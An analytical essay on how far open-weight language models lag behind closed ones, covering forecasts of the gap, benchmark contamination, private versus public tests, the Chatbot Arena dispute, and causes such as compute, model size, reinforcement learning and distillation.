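In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026), a founder of the company Doubleword, forecast that open models would catch up with closed ones on that date. Dborin measured the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, found that it had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and extended a straight line through the data until it reached zero.

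Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously and repeated the exercise on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag across them barely changed over the whole period, staying at just under five months. On the coding index, open models went from 15 months behind to a month or two, but on most of the other measures the lag grew moderately. The lag on the headline index fell so fast largely because of coding.

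Four of the 18 measures in the average are themselves indexes that combine other tests, so some results probably count more than once. The average is still better evidence than the single line, which could not have continued for long. The line reaches zero in December, so by January it would put open models ahead of closed ones, and nothing in the data explains why they would overtake. Raschka's analysis is dated 3 December, the day the gap was forecast to reach zero, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still three months and 31 points behind.

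The lag on the Intelligence Index had already stopped shrinking before Dborin wrote. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the same index and counted only open models that beat every earlier open model. The lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, fell to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and rose to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 but scored 51 to Claude Fable 5's 60.

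### Where the trend starts

The gap on yaroslavvb's chart is widest at DeepSeek V3, so a trend that starts there is bound to slope downwards. DeepSeek R1 came out less than a month later, and *how far behind are open models* puts the narrowest gap at its release, with the gap growing afterwards.

The post reached this result by a different method. It set score thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. This gave about 110 measurements. It dropped a threshold if the benchmark hadn't tested a model that would probably have crossed first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these decisions, some of which were manually overruled. The post put the current lag at four to six months on public tests and longer on private ones. The first model to cross a threshold often got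 lucky, and most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, so the method may make closed models look somewhat further ahead than they are.

Cloutier and colleagues see cycles instead of a trend. In each cycle, a closed developer pulls ahead with a breakthrough, and then the others work out how it was done and catch up. They find that open models took half as long to catch up in each new era. In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months, from o1-preview to the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1. In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

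The halving depends heavily on the 8.5-month figure. Both Raschka and the WeirdML team say the original DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, caught up with the September 2024 level after 4.3 months. If they are right, open models took slightly longer to catch up in the agent era than in the era before it. Three eras are also very few data points for a rule.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides some further evidence that the gap is closing. It applied a simplified calculation to METR's data on task length and found that open models lag by about 4.4 months. In the same data, the length of task that open models could handle doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. However, this is another straight-line forecast, and Mozilla describes the gap as resetting with every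 release cycle.

*On Kimi K3* reports that the model's preliminary score on the Epoch index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, even though Kimi K3 was the best candidate to break the pattern because it was much larger than earlier open models and came very close to the leaders. With the clear exception of coding, the evidence fits a lag that has fluctuated around four or five months since early 2025 better than one that is shrinking to zero.

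### Models that closed developers have not released

All of these estimates compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Closed developers also have models that they are still testing or have decided not to release, and Epoch's index leaves out any model without enough public results. A laboratory's best internal model is at least as good as the best one it sells, so, measurement error aside, every lag in this section is a lower bound on how far open models are behind the laboratories' best internal models.

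The time between training and release can add months to the gap. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They assume that Claude Mythos, which shares its underlying model with Claude Fable, finished training in mid-February 2026, about 114 days before Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Raschka found that Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind Fable 5 on 3 December. If the assumption about Mythos is right, Anthropic had had a model of that standard for about 291 days by then, or more than nine months.

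Changes in release policy can also affect the lag, even if open developers' abilities stay the same. If a closed developer holds its next model back for three months of safety testing, the best public model doesn't improve, and an open model released in the meantime will seem to have narrowed the gap. The 291 days measure how long a level of ability existed inside one company before anyone could download an American model that matched it. They don't measure how far Amazon's research is behind Anthropic's, because open developers have unreleased models too.

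## Do the tests treat open and closed models fairly?

The tests are not entirely fair. Public tests probably make open-weight models look better than they are. WeirdML's 2026 comparison of results on 17 benchmarks found open-weight models four to six months behind closed ones on tests with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose owners keep the questions secret. Other practices favor closed models, such as comparing the largest of them with very small open-weight ones.

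### Contamination and training towards a test

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions, or close copies, are in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers collect text from all over the web, where people post test questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early example. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones.

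A developer can also train towards a test without using any of its questions. It can train the model on thousands of similar tasks, then keep whichever version scores best. The model does improve, but mostly on tasks like those in the test.

Both practices can raise the scores of open and closed models. They distort the gap only if they are more common in one group or raise its scores more.

A model can score well on a public test without having memorized it. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 models on 3,076 questions from four public medical benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, they also showed the model only the answer choices and asked it to write the original question. The strongest models could reconstruct about one question in four. But each model's accuracy held up on the questions it could not reconstruct, so memory probably explains little of the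 scores.

The method is indirect, because a model can sometimes guess a question from unusual answer choices, and it may have seen a question that it fails to reconstruct. The multiple-choice format affected accuracy much more than memory did. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the models had to answer without seeing the choices. The two highest scorers, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, are closed, so there is no reason to think that only open-weight models have seen public test questions.

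Evaluators can also avoid contamination by using new questions. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical test built this way, the closed model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B scored 25.0%. Gemini 3 Pro, which is also closed, scored 18.3%.

### The lag on private tests

A WeirdML analysis measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached, and the delay differed between public and private tests.

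| | Public tests | Private tests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 9 | 8 |
| Lag in May 2026 | 4–6 months | 8–10 months |
| Examples | GPQA Diamond, OTIS Mock AIME, Terminal-Bench | FrontierMath, SimpleBench, ARC-AGI-2, WeirdML |

The lag on public tests is close to Epoch AI's estimate of four months for general ability. On both kinds of test, the lag was smallest around DeepSeek R1's release and has grown since then. The two sets have no tests in common, so their agreement is some evidence that the trend is real. Counting only Chinese open-weight models gives nearly the same result from July 2024 onwards, but before that their lag was notably longer.

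Results on WeirdML show how much the choice of test matters. Models must write programs for unusual machine learning problems, and the benchmark's owners run every model themselves. DeepSeek R1 matched o1-preview at several score levels on other benchmarks, but not on WeirdML. As of August 2025, eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open-weight model had matched it there.

The WeirdML team suspects that open-weight developers filter test questions out of their training data less thoroughly, train towards public tests, or both. They also speculate that the gap is even larger on real work than on private tests, because closed developers have more business customers and more varied data, and because private tests still resemble the kinds of tasks that every developer trains on.

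Another possible explanation is that the private tests measure different things. Many of the public tests are exams in school or university subjects, while the private ones include visual puzzles, trick questions and long programming tasks. The lag was longest on the three tests the team classed as reasoning, but all three are private, so the data can't show whether secrecy or subject matter is responsible.

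CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro has the same problem. The model trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on the two held-out tests and by 6 points or less on the public science and mathematics tests. But GPT-5.5 scored close to full marks on most of the public tests, which left little room for a larger gap.

### Why the private lag may be too long

Owners of private tests don't want to send their questions to a developer that might keep them, so the WeirdML team, METR and Epoch AI run Chinese open-weight models through other hosting companies that promise not to store the questions. These hosts sometimes introduce errors that make a model slightly worse than the version its developer published. Testers can compare several hosts, but small losses are hard to detect. Any losses that go undetected reduce open-weight models' scores, mainly on private tests. CAISI avoided this problem by running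 the models on its own servers.

Closed models can't run on the tester's servers, so the tester must send every question to the developer or to a cloud company that hosts the model. Truong and colleagues point out that a developer could record the questions and later train on them, even by accident. The WeirdML team found possible leaks in two private tests. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, and the ARC puzzles have passed through closed developers' APIs. If the leaks helped, closed models reached some scores earlier than they otherwise would have, and the measured lag of open models is too long.

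The team's method of timing the gaps can also exaggerate how far behind a particular model is. One measurement puts Kimi K2.5 about ten months behind, although it was closer to the frontier than that. The method counts every gap that a new model closes, including old ones, and Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model to reach a score that a closed model had reached ten months earlier. This matters most for tests that rarely include open-weight models. The team left out some measurements for this reason, and it overruled Claude Opus 4.7's judgements only to include more measurements.

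The scores also vary in quality. The team's own audit found that only six of the 17 benchmarks had one independent tester running every model in a comparable way. About 70% of the scores for GSM8K, a public set of school word problems, came from developers' own reports.

Mixing results from different testers can create a false gap. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI measured 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 79% for GPT-5.5, a difference of 33 points. The ARC Prize Foundation's official score for GPT-5.5 is 85%, because the foundation calculates scores differently. Comparing that score with CAISI's result for DeepSeek would give a gap of 39 points.

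Most of these problems make the lag on private tests look longer than it is, so the estimate of eight to ten months is probably somewhat too high. They are unlikely to explain the whole difference between private and public tests, because the lag is nearly twice as long on private tests, and CAISI, which had no hosting problem, also found a lag of eight months.

### Public and private questions in one factual test

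Comparing public and private questions within the same test is a better check for contamination, because the subject and difficulty can be the same. Artificial Analysis did this for AA-Omniscience v1.1 in October 2026. Across 86 models, net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If many developers had trained on those questions, the public scores should have been higher.

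The result doesn't rule out cheating by a single model. With a correlation of 0.991, the typical mismatch is about 13% of the standard deviation of the models' net scores. If that standard deviation were 25 points, for example, a mismatch of about 3 points would be normal, so a small unfair gain could go unnoticed.

A factual test might suffer less than a reasoning test for two reasons. First, practising contest mathematics helps with new contest problems because the same methods work again, but memorising the answer to one obscure question about contract law doesn't help with the next. Second, AA-Omniscience is fairly new. Jackson and colleagues released the first version in November 2025, whereas MMLU and GSM8K, two of the public tests in the WeirdML team's comparison, date from 2020 and 2021.

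Jackson and colleagues drew all the questions from the same kinds of source, so a developer that trained its model on more of those sources would raise the model's scores on both sets equally. This would be legitimate, because the test measures knowledge of what the sources say. Training a model to abstain more often would also raise both scores. Comparing the two sets can therefore detect leaked questions but not training towards the test in general.

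There is little sign that using published questions has made the gap in factual accuracy between open and closed models look smaller than it is. This finding doesn't apply to reasoning tests, where training towards the test is easier and results on public and private questions differ more.

### What private tests cost

Private tests make it harder for developers to game the results, but outsiders have to trust the owner because they can't check the answer key for errors, repeat the test, or confirm that it measures what its name implies. For example, a test called "general intelligence" could consist mainly of programming questions.

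The owner of a private test may also have a conflict of interest. Truong and colleagues give the example of Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and also ranks models on its private SEAL tests. Even if Scale AI never leaks a question, its customers' training data may contain tasks that resemble the tests, because the same company designed both.

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's questions, answers and exact scoring rules secret while publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. They base this on the SAT, the American university admission test. The College Board keeps current SAT questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. An AI test needs stricter secrecy because a human candidate forgets most of the questions, while a developer's computers can store them all. The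 test's owner therefore also has to replace questions regularly.

For comparing open and closed models, keeping the questions secret but publishing the test's design seems better than publishing everything, since anyone can train on a published question. Some researchers would rather publish everything and keep adding new questions, because any secrecy favours companies with special access. FrontierMath shows that this worry is reasonable.

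Testers have been moving toward private tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its general index because the test had become too easy, and gave private tests more weight. Later that month, tests with private questions or answers made up 45% of the index, up from 40%.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a message, reads replies from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each opponent. A model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time.

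Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the Arena favoured a few large companies. They studied 2 million votes on 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025 and made four main complaints:

- **Private testing:** Some companies tried out many versions of a model in secret and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.
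- **Data:** Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.
- **Exposure:** OpenAI's and Google's models appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, ten times the maximum for the Allen Institute for AI.
- **Removal:** The Arena had stopped showing 205 models without an announcement, although its official list of retired models contained only 47. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or open-source.

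Arena data matter because developers can train on them. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from the Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena, which runs the Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. That is a fair criticism of the 112% figure, but the experiment still shows that Arena data help a model with Arena-style prompts.

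The two sides nearly agree on the share of data that went to open models. LMArena put it at 40.9% and accused Singh and colleagues of putting it at 8.8%. But the lower figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the researchers' total to about 39%. Open models made up 124 of the 243 models in the study, about half, so they did receive less data per model than closed ones. LMArena explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

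The argument over private testing is partly about luck. Suppose a company submits 50 identical models, and chance moves each score by about 5 points. The highest score will be about 11 points too high on average. LMArena found an effect of that size in a simulation with 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A model that leads another by 11 points beats it less than 52% of the time, and the advantage shrinks as new votes come in.

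Singh and colleagues published a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply from the Arena's side, argued that this number depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It also said that the simulation confused luck with real differences between versions, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best version.

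LMArena is probably right that luck adds little once a model has thousands of votes. But a company that picks the best of 27 different versions also selects for whatever Arena visitors like, which may not make the model more accurate. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use. Willison was not surprised that companies able to choose their best score from dozens of attempts ended up at the top.

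The differences in data, exposure and removal favoured closed developers, but the most extreme case of private testing in the study helped an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 4.

Both sides also had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own open-weight models. Cohere began the study after noticing that one of them appeared less often than closed models did. LMArena said that any company could test versions privately and that it had helped Cohere test nine in early 2025. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to limit developers to about three versions at a time and publish every score.

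The Arena is weak evidence of logical correctness and factuality because visitors vote for the answer they prefer and may not check whether it is true. In a study by Gudibande and colleagues, crowd workers rated an imitation model's answers highly even though the model did much worse than ChatGPT on factual questions. Votes can thus hide or exaggerate a model's lead in accuracy.

### Small open models against large closed ones

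Some papers report a gap between open and closed models after testing only small open ones. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) asked models to find stories with the same underlying plot. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82 out of 1, while versions of Llama 3 with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters scored about 0.35. The paper describes this as closed-source models outperforming open-source ones.

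The Llama models did no better than chance at choosing which of two stories was the closer match, and the larger model did no better than the smaller. The result is therefore very weak evidence of how an open-weight model with hundreds of billions of parameters would perform. The only problem is the general label. McGovern and colleagues had a good reason to use Llama, since their main experiment examined the models' internal calculations at several sizes.

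*ADRA-Bank* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with questions about academic papers. Given the right sources and a research plan, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 78% correctly. Qwen2.5-7B, the best open-weight model in the results by domain, averaged about 45%. The open models tested had 1 to 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 dates from September 2024. DeepSeek R1, a far larger open-weight model with reasoning training, was already available in 2025.

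*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) shows that the gap depends on which open model is tested. Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, trailed the best closed model by 5.1 points on MMLU Pro and 3.4 points on SuperGPQA, two broad tests of academic questions. For models of around 14 billion parameters, which are easier to run locally, the loss in accuracy was 11–13%. The gap also varied by test, and even the large Qwen model was 12.9 points behind on a third one, NaturalReasoning.

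The same thing happens among models from a single company. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical tests, smaller models from six developers scored on average 8.7 points below the same developers' larger ones.

Comparing a small open model with a large closed one can still make sense. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company needs to know how much accuracy it would lose by using a model that fits on its own computers. But the result applies to that small model, not to open-weight models in general.

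### Testing a model or testing a product

A closed model in a chat window comes with hidden instructions, tools and filters. Tools usually raise scores, filters can lower them by blocking harmless questions, and hidden instructions can do either. If the evaluator runs an open-weight model without these, the test compares a complete product with a model on its own.

Testing a model through an API removes some of the additions, but not always all. Artificial Analysis says a closed model may lose points when every available API blocks a question, although it considers the effect too small to matter. It also lists Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 with a setting called "Default Fallback", which presumably means a different model can answer when Anthropic's safeguards stop the first one. If so, those scores are for a system of more than one model.

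Guo and colleagues tested both finished research products and the models alone. Google's product, which has to plan the research and find its own sources, was 60% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 78% accurate on the same kind of question when it was given an expert's plan and the right sources. Part of the product's weakness was therefore in planning and searching, but testing only products would have made it look like a weakness of the model.

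The software around an open-weight model can also limit its performance, as Humanize may have done with Kimi K3 in First Proof's test of research mathematics. That test compared systems fairly, but it can't show how much of the failure was due to Kimi K3 itself.

Limits on answer length can also decide the result. *OckBench* (2025), whose results now include models from 2026, counts the tokens that models use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 on a medium setting were almost equally accurate, at 82.5% and 82.0%, but DeepSeek used 83,600 tokens and GPT-5.4 used 3,200. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, DeepSeek would probably fail many of the questions. Artificial Analysis lets each reasoning model use the maximum that its developer allows, which favors models that use many tokens.

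Identical settings aren't always fair either. GLM-5.2, for example, did worse on CAISI's mathematics contests without its developer's prompt. An evaluator can use the same prompt for every model or the best prompt for each, but has to report which it did.

### What a fair comparison needs

- **Comparable models:** the best available of each kind, or models of similar size, with their names and sizes in the conclusion.
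- **Protected questions:** private or newly written questions, a published test design, and separate scores for public and private questions.
- **Sound hosting:** open-weight models on the tester's own servers, or on a host whose results match the developer's.
- **Matching conditions:** the same tools and the same token limit, with the number of tokens and the cost beside each score.
- **One tester:** the same organisation running every model several times and publishing all the results, including those of versions that a developer later dropped.
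- **Exact records:** the model version, settings and date of each run, because a closed model can change under the same name.

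## What causes the gap?

The largest cause is probably unequal computing power. The companies behind the best closed models have about ten times as much as many open-weight developers, and they use it to train larger models, run more experiments and give their models more practice. Open-weight developers make up part of the difference by copying known methods and training on closed models' answers. Publishing a model's weights does not in itself make the model less accurate.

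### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. With more compute, a developer can train a larger model, use more text or do more reasoning training, which should improve both logical correctness and factuality.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, about 11 times as many. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If it is wrong by a factor of three, the true ratio could be as low as 4 or as high as 34. The table compares three pairs of models and gives their scores on the May 2026 edition of Epoch's capabilities index.

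| Open-weight model | Operations | Score | Closed model | Operations | Score | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 | 119 |

Each open-weight model came out three to six months after the closed model it was compared with and scored about as well with far less compute. A developer that starts later can use better methods, some of which the leading developers paid to discover. So a lack of compute delays an open-weight developer but doesn't stop it from reaching a given score.

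Epoch's data include no compute estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A common rule of thumb, that training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, gives a rough estimate for Kimi K3. The model uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so training it on 30 trillion tokens (a round number chosen for illustration) would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is three times the figure for Kimi K2.5 but less than a third of the figure for GPT-5. Moonshot also told The Batch that changes to the design and training data had made training about 2.5 times as efficient per operation as before.

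According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies use most of their compute for experiments rather than final training runs, and Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company with more compute can test more ideas at full scale. Some ideas also save more compute in larger training runs, which gives the richest companies a further advantage.

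Smaller developers, most famously DeepSeek, invent important methods, partly because they have to be efficient. But larger companies can adopt those methods too once they are published. Open-weight developers also need time to copy closed models. Even if one understood a new closed model on the day of its release, it might need three months to train its own version, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. That would produce a lag of several months, similar to the one analysts measure.

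### Size

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion. Developers of closed models almost always keep the number secret. They may do so for commercial reasons, because a model's size largely determines what it costs to run, and customers who knew the size could work out the profit margin.

A larger model should help most with factual recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) explains that a model has to store facts it can't work out by reasoning, such as the year an organisation was founded. A model may be able to guess that the year falls between 1500 and 2025, but that leaves about 500 possibilities, and storing the right one takes about 9 bits.

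This would explain why open-weight models caught up on contest mathematics before they did on facts. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot's report on Kimi K3 argues that open developers spent two years improving reasoning training while most of their models stayed at around a trillion parameters. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), with 375 billion parameters, fits this pattern. On AA-Omniscience, it hallucinated far less than three closed models but answered fewer questions correctly than any of them.

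In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) estimated the minimum size of closed models by testing how well they had memorized famous texts. He gave models short fragments of 37 texts, such as *Hamlet* and the Bible, and asked for the next word. Larger models predict the next word correctly more often. Nikolić measured this relationship on 19 open-weight models and used it to estimate the size of 21 closed ones. The estimated minimum was 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4.

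The true sizes could be much larger. The same method gave minimums of 405 billion parameters for Kimi K2.5 and 111 billion for Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro, and both have about a trillion. The minimums are low partly because these models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they recall fewer facts than their full size would suggest. GPT-5.4 could therefore be anywhere from a ninth of the size of MiMo V2 Pro to larger than it. Without better figures, nobody outside the closed companies can tell how much of their models' lead in recall comes from size.

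### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

Most reasoning training today is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks the attempts, and the training reinforces the successful ones. The task, the tools for attempting it and the checking program make up an environment. For a coding task, an environment might contain a faulty program, a command line and tests that the repaired program must pass.

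Reinforcement learning should improve reasoning much more than recall. Suppose a model solves an equation in 2 of 16 attempts, and both times it checks its answer by substituting it back into the equation. Training will make that habit more common, and the habit will help with other equations. If the model doesn't know when Denmark signed the Treaty of Kiel, however, it can't work out the date in any of its 16 attempts, and rewarding a lucky guess teaches it one date at most. Reinforcement learning can still reduce hallucination if the grading program scores "I don't know" higher than a wrong answer.

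*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) argues that the market for training environments helps open-weight developers keep up. A few leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and the companies that follow them, often Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. On this view, open-weight models will stay close to closed models wherever someone can build an environment that resembles the benchmark. Lambert expects keeping up to become harder as training moves from coding into fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where much of the data is private. He admits that there is very little evidence yet on how models compare in those fields.

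Results published since then are mixed. In July, The Batch reported scores on GDPval-AA v2, which compares models' work on tasks from finance, healthcare, law and other professions. Kimi K3 scored 1,668, behind only Claude Fable 5 (1,760) and GPT-5.6 Sol (1,743). If the scores follow the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer Kimi K3's work to Fable 5's about 37% of the time. The deficit is fairly small for the kind of work in which Lambert expected open-weight models to struggle, though developers can train towards this benchmark as they can towards others.

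The gap was much larger in brain-imaging research. *NIBench* (2026) gave 19 models 56 analysis tasks, first with a written protocol and then without one. Removing the protocol lowered average scores by 0.09 points out of 1 for the closed models and by 0.38 for the open-weight models. The closed models may have had more practice in deciding how to approach specialised work, but model size could explain the result just as well. The researchers ran the open-weight models on local machines, and the best two had only 122 billion and 27 billion parameters.

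### Feedback from paying users

A company that runs its own model can see what customers ask for and where the model fails, within the limits of its privacy rules. It can turn common failures into new training tasks. Subscriptions also pay for more compute. Cloutier and colleagues describe cycles in which a leader pulls ahead partly by releasing a new model to many users.

An open-weight developer gets less of this feedback because much of the use happens outside its own services. Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. The model's developer doesn't see those requests unless the host shares its records. It may not receive any of the revenue either, and Lambert explains that developers use licence terms like Meta's revenue threshold to secure a share.

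User feedback should matter most for long practical jobs such as coding, where users quickly notice a failure, and less for obscure facts, which users often can't check. The evidence for this is thin, and no published experiment seems to measure how much user feedback improves a model. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they preferred Fable for their daily work. Experience with users might be the reason, but they also credit Anthropic's better software around the model.

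### How much does distillation narrow the gap?

In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, as LMSYS did with Vicuna in 2023. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by a model builder at the AI company Zyphra, says these answers are now mostly a starting point, and the big improvements come later from reinforcement learning. A developer can't replace that later stage with another model's answers, because its model has to learn from its own attempts.

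*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much a model improves when it is trained on another model's reasoning rather than on correct answers alone. The student was Llama 3.2 3B, a very small open-weight model, and the teachers were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

| Training | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH (contest problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
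| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from a closed model | 52–55% | 12–16% |

The reasoning helped enormously on easy problems and very little on hard ones. The student model's size is one likely reason. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from its larger R1 model scored nearly as well as R1 on MATH (92.8% against 97.3%) but much worse on GPQA's science questions (49.1% against 71.5%), according to figures collected by Epoch AI.

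Chinese developers have almost certainly collected answers from American models, but the effect on their own models is disputed. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that the exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all collected by MiniMax and Moonshot. That is enough to improve a model noticeably, but DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, was too small to matter much.

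Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, went further in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development work and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

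The agencies inferred this central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and their advisory doesn't measure how much any model improved. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the sources it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weren't released until August and September 2025. It also reports that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been on sale for only five weeks when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, so this data probably affected only the last stages of training.

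Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July (republished by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). The officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

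There seems to be no published estimate of how many months distillation takes off the lag. The closest is from Epoch AI, which guesses that distillation lets a developer reach a similar level of general ability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. If the reduction were fourfold, an 11-fold difference in compute would shrink to about threefold. Epoch calls the evidence patchy, and its figure is for compute, not months or benchmark points. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues) presents a way to detect how heavily a model has drawn on others, but doesn't show how much worse the model would be without distillation.

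Such an estimate would also have to consider what developers would do without distillation. The Zyphra author points out that Chinese companies could hire experts at home to write training examples of similar quality, and thinks they use American models mainly because it is much cheaper and easier. If so, blocking distillation would raise their costs and slow them down, but by less than you would expect from the amount of distilled data. On present evidence, the two people who spoke to Reuters therefore have the better case, since distillation clearly helps but can't replace reinforcement learning or a large base model.

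### Is openness itself a cause?

The size of the gap depends on which companies choose to publish their models' weights. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, the gap would disappear without any model getting better or worse. Companies also change their minds about publishing. Meta promoted open models in 2024, turned to closed ones in 2026 and then released Muse Spark Open. Baidu switched from closed to open with ERNIE 4.5 after the success of DeepSeek R1.

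Companies that make both kinds of model provide the best evidence. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is probably Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. This fits an earlier statement by Meta's Alexandr Wang that the company was preparing to publish Muse Spark 1.2. The open model scores only about one point lower on Artificial Analysis' general index, and if Lambert is right, the extra training could account for the difference. Meta's best closed model, Muse Wonder, is well ahead of both, but Meta had announced it only a few days earlier and chose not to publish it.

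OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and the closed GPT-5 two days apart in August 2025. GPT-5 scored 9 points higher on Epoch AI's index, but Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 13 times as much compute to train it. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, released in July 2025, scored 145.8, and its closed Qwen3-Max, released in September, scored 144.9, a difference well within the margin of error. Alibaba used about three times as much compute to train Qwen3-Max. However, Qwen3-235B had been through reasoning training, while Epoch tested an ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-Max, and this difference in training may have cancelled out Qwen3-Max's advantage in compute.

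Small closed models also show that keeping a model's weights private does not in itself make it more accurate. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) tested how well models write programs for quantum computers. The closed models averaged 0.54 out of 1, compared with 0.31 for the open-weight models, but GPT-5.4 Nano, OpenAI's smallest model in the test, did no better than several open-weight models.

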